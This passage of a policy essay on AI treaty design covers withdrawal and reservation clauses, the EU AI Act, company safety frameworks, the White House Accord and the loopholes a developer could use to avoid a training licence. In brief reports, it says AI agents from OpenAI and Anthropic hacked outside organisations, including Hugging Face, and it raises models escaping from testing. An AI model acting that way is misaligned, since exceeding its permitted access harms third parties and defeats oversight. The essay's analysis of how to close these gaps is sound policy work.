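A drafter alarmed by these events might leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a party generally can't leave a treaty that lacks such a clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In either case, the party must give twelve months' notice.

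A treaty without exits may attract no members, or its members may break it openly when they feel threatened. Kolb raises the first worry about the landmine treaty, warning that states may decline to join treaties on the conduct of war if they fear that the rules on leaving will trap them at a disadvantage. The treaty's rule against leaving during a war may also have encouraged the five states to leave while they were still at peace, since they had seen what happened to Ukraine, which had waited. None of them gave this as a reason, so it remains a guess.

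Ukraine's case partly supports the second worry. The lock did not stop Ukraine from declaring itself free of the treaty, but it kept Ukraine a party, and Ukraine still supplied an updated plan for clearing mined land at the December 2025 meeting. Partial compliance is useful in a landmine treaty, because every cleared field helps somebody, but it is worth much less under a training limit, where one model beyond the limit may be enough to do the damage.

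Membership figures don't clearly show whether easy exits attract members. The landmine treaty bans reservations and doesn't let members leave during a war, yet 122 countries signed it in two days in December 1997, though the United States and China never joined. The AI convention offers a choice about companies, broad exclusions, soft wording and a quick exit, and after two years it has one ratification. This is weak evidence that easy exits fail to attract members, because ratifying often takes years. But they have not brought members in quickly.

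Banning withdrawal from an AI treaty would probably be a mistake, because the United States and China are very unlikely to give up the right to leave. Drafters can do more by making withdrawal slow and visible, and by attaching duties to it.

### Notice, reasons and duties that outlast membership

Treaties differ a good deal in how fast they let a party go.

| Treaty | From notice to exit | Reasons required | Further limit |
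|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery Convention, 1956 | 6 months to 3½ years, since exit comes only at the end of a three-year period | No | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days | Yes, the extraordinary events that endanger its supreme interests | None |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | 6 months | Yes, in full | No exit during a war |
| AI convention, 2024 | 3 to 4 months | No | None |

The right length for a notice period depends on how fast a departing state could do harm. Latvia had no mines left when it withdrew from the Ottawa Convention, and Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* says only that leaving allows the country to start planning for the return of mines. An AI developer, however, could have its chips, data and improved training methods ready on the day its government gave notice, and begin a forbidden training run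 the day after the withdrawal took effect.

A year's notice would therefore protect the remaining parties much better than the AI convention's three months. But it would also deter a government from joining if it fears having to restrain its developers for a year after a rival has cheated. The treaty can address this fear by normally requiring twelve months' notice, but only thirty days' if inspectors have confirmed that another party exceeded the limit.

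A duty to give reasons is easy for governments to meet and restrains them very little. Nobody could reject Poland's explanation or demand a better one. But if a state files its explanation at the start of the notice period, the other parties at least learn what they would have to fix. An AI treaty could require a meeting within thirty days, while the other parties still have time to offer, for example, an extra inspection of a rival laboratory that worries the departing state. Some explanations will still be vague, because the state may not want to reveal how it learned about the laboratory.

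After leaving, Estonia remains bound by the Geneva Conventions and the general law of war, and its notice says so. It cannot, for instance, aim mines at civilians. A state that left an AI treaty would have almost nothing comparable to fall back on, because hardly any other international law limits the training of models. Leaving does not cancel responsibility for earlier breaches, but a drafter should add duties that continue for a fixed time:

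- inspectors keep access, for two years, to models that the state trained as a party;
- the state keeps secret whatever it learned from inspecting others.

Both duties need enforcement. A government that has just withdrawn from the treaty has little reason to open its data centres, unless the remaining parties have agreed to stop selling it advanced chips if it refuses. This threat would worry a small state more than one that makes its own chips.

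### Leaving and coming back with a reservation

Bolivia found a way to add a reservation after joining a treaty. It joined the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs in 1976 without reserving the right to chew coca leaf, a traditional practice that the convention required it to end. It withdrew in June 2011 and applied in December to rejoin with a reservation allowing the practice. According to the United Nations notice of its application, Bolivia would rejoin only if the other parties authorised the reservation.

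The Single Convention gave its parties twelve months to object to Bolivia's reservation. Blocking it required objections from one third of them, or 61 of 183, according to UNODC's *Bolivia to re-accede to UN drug convention*. Only 15 had objected by the deadline of 10 January 2013. Bolivia was a party again on 10 February, according to Youngers's *Bolivia Officially Returns as a Party to the 1961 Single Convention*.

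Portugal and the Netherlands objected two days before the deadline (United Nations, *Portugal*, 2013; United Nations, *Netherlands*, 2013). Ireland thought the reservation raised doubts about Bolivia's commitment to the treaty. Romania did not formally object, but it pointed out in a declaration that Bolivia had rejoined soon after leaving and had made no reservation when it first joined (United Nations, 2013).

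WOLA, an American group that campaigns on human rights in Latin America, defended the manoeuvre as legitimate under the treaty, though rare and controversial. The military dictatorship that governed Bolivia in 1976 ignored the rights of indigenous people, so nobody asked for a reservation when it was still easy to make one. This is a good argument for Bolivia but would be a poor rule for a training limit, because any new government could say that its predecessor had negotiated badly.

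Under a full ban, Arcadia could leave the AI treaty but could not return with an exemption for its army. The exemption would be void, so Arcadia would have to accept the original terms or stay out. A protected core gives the same result for the listed articles, but Arcadia could still leave and return with a reservation against the Court. A drafter who wants to prevent this could add one sentence: "A state that has withdrawn may rejoin only on the terms that bound it before." That sentence would also keep out a state like Bolivia, which wanted one modest exemption and accepted the rest of the treaty.

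Neither clause stops Arcadia from withdrawing, training a model far beyond the limit during a year outside the treaty, and then rejoining without any reservation and keeping the model. The treaty therefore needs to require a returning state to declare every model it trained while it was away, and either delete those beyond the limit or place them under the inspectors' seal. Some governments would then stay out for good, but the other parties may prefer that to readmitting a state with a head start.

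## Making the commitment reach frontier developers

An AI treaty would reach a frontier developer through five successive steps, and the developer could avoid the commitment at any of them, even if no state had made a reservation.

| Link | What has to happen | How an exemption can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty | The state promises to control everyone who trains models | The text covers only some developers or some uses |
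| National law | The legislature turns the promise into rules for companies | The law comes late, or contains an exception that the treaty lacks |
| Licence | A regulator decides who may train | The regulator grants waivers or approves every applicant |
| Inspection | Somebody checks what the developer did | Inspectors see only what the developer chooses to show |
| Penalty | A regulator or court punishes a breach | The fine is too small, or nobody brings a case |

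The Council of Europe's AI convention only weakly commits states to regulate frontier developers, because it lets each party choose whether to apply its main chapters to private companies.

The second link is a particular problem in the United States, where many treaties have no effect on companies until Congress passes a law to carry them out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a treaty duty against Texas because neither the treaty nor any act of Congress had made the duty part of domestic law. An AI treaty of this kind would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it and then a majority in both houses to pass the law carrying it out.

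Congress passed the law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998, eighteen months after the Senate voted to approve the treaty. The law lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention contains no such exception, but its ban on reservations did not stop Congress from creating one in domestic law. Presidents do not appear to have used this power, but a similar clause in an AI law could let them block inspections of the data centres that worry other countries most.

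### The EU's AI Act as a working chain

The European Union has the most developed chain for frontier models. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Act does not require a licence, so the developer does not have to wait for permission.

The Commission gained powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also fine a company just for refusing to supply information. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

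The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices in response.

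Inspection is the weaker part. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including how much computing a developer used. If the EU cannot check, a developer just above a threshold can report a figure just below it.

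Penalties also need to exceed what a developer gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion and so faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it expects to earn an extra €1 billion from an illegal model and has an even chance of getting caught, its expected fine is at most €300 million, and a purely commercial developer would train the model. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market is a stronger deterrent. For a training limit, the equivalent would be an order to stop the run and delete the model.

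Evidence of an illegal training run may also take years to emerge. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft EU rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, to a maximum of ten years.

### Signing part of the EU's code

Companies can limit some of their commitments under the AI Act in a way that resembles a reservation. The Act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that 13 independent experts wrote the code, which has three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter concerns only developers of the most advanced models.

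Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. In a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*, xAI called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "an over-reach". Meta declined to sign any of the code, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but still not Meta. Major Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

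A valid reservation changes a state's duty under a treaty. xAI signed only one chapter of the code, but the Act's rules on transparency and copyright still apply to it, so its choice changed only how it must prove that it complies. The same is true of Meta, which signed none of the three chapters. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that has not signed the code must "demonstrate compliance through other means".

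Refusing to sign therefore gains a company less than it might seem. Mätzler infers from the first information requests that the AI Office expects developers either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so refusing may even leave a company worse off.

A treaty could use the same arrangement by letting developers choose how to prove compliance but not whether to comply. That requires a binding law to back the code. Without that law, xAI's partial signature would have worked just like a reservation, and Meta would have had no duty at all.

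### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Frontier developers also write their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will apply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment in the EU's code that requires a developer to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, and to describe the arrangement in its framework. An inspector would then know whom to question. But the developer still decides much of what its framework promises, and some frameworks let the developer promise less if a rival goes ahead.

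OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

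Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, dropped the company's general commitment to pause training on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A 2025 version had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had created the danger first. In version 3, Anthropic promised to delay development only if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

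The companies reasonably argue that one developer's restraint may protect nobody if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. But each company judges for itself whether a rival has done so, and it has a financial interest in the answer. If two developers have such clauses, one's mistaken belief that the other has gone ahead could lead both to relax their safeguards.

A binding treaty would remove most of the justification for these clauses, because the rival would face the same duty. The clauses could still survive in domestic law. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

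Suppose Arcadia used a similar law to carry out its treaty duties. A developer could add a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its safeguards when a competitor moved ahead, and could then do so without breaking Arcadian law. Arcadia would be in breach of the treaty without having made a reservation. The treaty could prevent this with one sentence: "No party shall permit a developer to depart from a duty under this Treaty because of another developer's conduct." Inspectors should establish whether a rival has broken the limit, and governments should decide how to respond if it has.

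### The White House Accord

The United States has tried to reach its developers without a treaty or a statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

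The two-page text calls for four layers of control at any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

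The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

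The dates are more precise than the duties. A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not started work, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The January standards are "internal", so two companies could meet the deadline with very different standards. The promise about the board is weaker still, because each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January, in the White House's words, reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

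Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that ignored it would face bad publicity and an annoyed president. This may matter a good deal to companies that want government contracts and light regulation, but how much depends on what the president of the day cares about.

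People harmed by a model have to rely on other laws. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The plaintiffs are suing under a California computer-crime law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Such suits can reach a developer when no regulator does, but only after the harm is done.

To make the accord binding, Congress would need to replace "should" with "must" and define the companies it covers by what they do rather than by whether they signed, since Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories. It would also have to set the minimum standards itself or tell an agency to set them. The auditors would need to report to that agency as well as to the board, because a company that hires and pays its auditor can otherwise replace one whose findings it dislikes. The agency would also need the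 power to stop training runs and impose fines.

The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to put its measures into law. But Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball reported in September that Congress was at an impasse. Uuk's newsletter reports that Democrats then won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Overriding a Trump veto would still require a two-thirds vote in each house.

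The standards would also have to be public. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from an American campaign group and its allies, asks the administration to publish its separate framework for reviewing frontier models so that Congress can use it to write legislation. If a regulator keeps its criteria secret, other governments can't tell whether it has refused a dangerous model or approved it.

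A treaty would create a duty towards other countries, which even a strict American statute would not. With only the statute, Congress could repeal it the following year without breaking any promise to China.

### A licence before training

Suppose Article 6 of the hypothetical AI treaty reads: "Each party shall forbid any person to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in total without a licence." Northgate, a hypothetical developer in Arcadia, wants to train such a model without applying for a licence.

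An inspector can estimate the computing used from four numbers:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Northgate has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of their top speed. Together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

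The share of top speed achieved is the hardest of the four to check. If the inspector knows only that all the chips ran for 60 days, the total could be a legal 7.8 × 10²⁵ or so at 30% of top speed, or an illegal 1.3 × 10²⁶ at 50%. The treaty could presume 50% unless the developer's logs prove a lower figure, which would give Northgate a reason to keep good logs and show them.

It might try four ways of avoiding the licence.

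| Route | Clause that would stop it | Evidence an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Research exception | "Article 6 applies whatever the purpose of the training." | Chip counts, usage logs and the length of the run |
| Defence contract | "Article 6 applies to training by or for armed forces, and no party may waive it." | A list of military data centres, and chip sales records to test the list |
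| Foreign subsidiary | "A developer must count all computing used on a model by companies it controls, in any country." | Ownership records, cloud-computing bills and logs of model transfers |
| Internal-only use | "The developer must hold the licence before training begins, whether or not it will release the model." | Dated training logs, stored copies of the model and staff testimony |

Northgate could claim that the run is research, and existing law offers some support for this. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* quotes Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. In a treaty about training, that wording would create the same loophole as the research exclusion in the Council of Europe's convention. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations already keeps the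 treaty from burdening universities, since hardly any could afford a run that large. Because the clause applies whatever the run's purpose, an inspector would not have to decide whether Northgate's scientists were sincere.

If Arcadia's army orders the model and Northgate trains it in a commercial data centre, the evidence is the same as it would be for a civilian customer. Training at a secret military site is much harder to detect. Inspectors could compare the number of chips that manufacturers sold in Arcadia with the number they found at declared sites. If 15,000 were missing, those chips could reach the threshold in about 193 days at 40% of top speed. The gap would not prove that anyone had trained a model, since Arcadia might have exported or scrapped the chips, but it would justify asking where they went. The words "no party may waive it" are meant to stop Arcadia's law from giving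 a minister the kind of power that Congress gave the president over chemical inspections.

**Foreign subsidiaries.** Northgate could perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations in Arcadia, then send the unfinished model to a subsidiary in Estoria for another 6 × 10²⁵. Each run is below the threshold, but together they exceed it by 20%. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an imperfect model for closing this gap. It requires each party to extend its criminal law to what its nationals do abroad, but this covers only people ("natural persons"), not companies.

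If Estoria is a party, it must apply Article 6 too, and the two regulators can compare records. If it isn't, inspectors cannot enter the Estorian data centre, and Estoria may object to Arcadia regulating a company on its soil. Arcadia can avoid much of that dispute by regulating the parent company, Northgate. It can forbid Northgate to pay for, receive or use an unlicensed model, and check Northgate's records for payments and file transfers. It would be harder to catch a parent company that never brings the model into Arcadia.

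**Internal-only use.** Northgate could say that nobody outside the company will ever use the model. Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's Act covers such models. One argument is that the Act applies to general-purpose models only when a developer places them on the market, so it does not cover a model that stays inside the company. Apollo Research finds this unpersuasive because, in its view, a developer that uses a model internally has usually built it into a larger AI system, and Recital 97 of the Act then treats the model as placed on the market.

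Apollo's reading seems sensible, but a drafter should not let a central commitment depend on how a recital is read. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents have already raised the related question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Article 6 avoids both questions because its duty applies before there is a model to use or release.

Evidence for this route is the hardest to obtain. With no product on sale, inspectors may not know there is anything to look for, which makes whistleblowers valuable. Northgate could also claim that it used its chips during the 60 days to answer customers' questions rather than for training. Inspectors could check that claim against its records of customer traffic, if the treaty gives them access.

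### What a ban on state reservations protects

If Arcadia could make reservations to Article 6, it could exclude defence contractors when it joined. Northgate's defence model would then be lawful under both the treaty and Arcadian law, and Belmark could only object. If the treaty bans reservations, Arcadia breaches it by letting Northgate train the model without a licence, and Belmark can complain without first arguing about the treaty's object and purpose. The ban also stops developers from lobbying for a reservation when their government is joining and most needs support at home.

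But the ban does not itself forbid Northgate to do anything. If Arcadian law exempts defence contractors, Northgate has committed no crime in Arcadia. Belmark's complaint is against Arcadia, which can answer by changing the law. By then, however, Northgate may have finished training, and governments do not ordinarily punish people for acts that were legal at the time.

A later law can cause the same problem. American courts apply a new statute even when it conflicts with an earlier treaty, if Congress's intention is clear. The United States could therefore join a treaty that banned all reservations, pass a strict licensing law, and exempt military models five years later. American developers could rely on the exemption at home even though it would break the treaty.

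National officials also decide whether to enforce the laws they have, and officials in Mauritania and Niger seldom enforced their laws against slavery. An AI regulator with twenty staff and no access to logs could likewise leave Article 6 unenforced, even if the treaty banned reservations.

Northgate could use any of its four routes without a state making a reservation, so the treaty has to close them with the clauses in the table. The ban on reservations then stops a state from exempting itself from those clauses when it joins.

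Drafters can rely less on national law by writing more of the steps needed to bind developers into the treaty itself. The treaty could require each party to give its regulator power to stop a training run, set a minimum penalty tied to the developer's turnover, and let international inspectors see company logs directly. States with different legal systems will resist some of these terms, and a more detailed treaty will take longer to negotiate.

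The treaty could also require a state to have its licensing law in force, and to send the text to the other parties, before it ratifies. This would delay the treaty's entry into force, and the United States would need Congress to act first. But the other governments could read the law before accepting Arcadia as a party, and would find the exemption for defence contractors while they could still insist on its removal.
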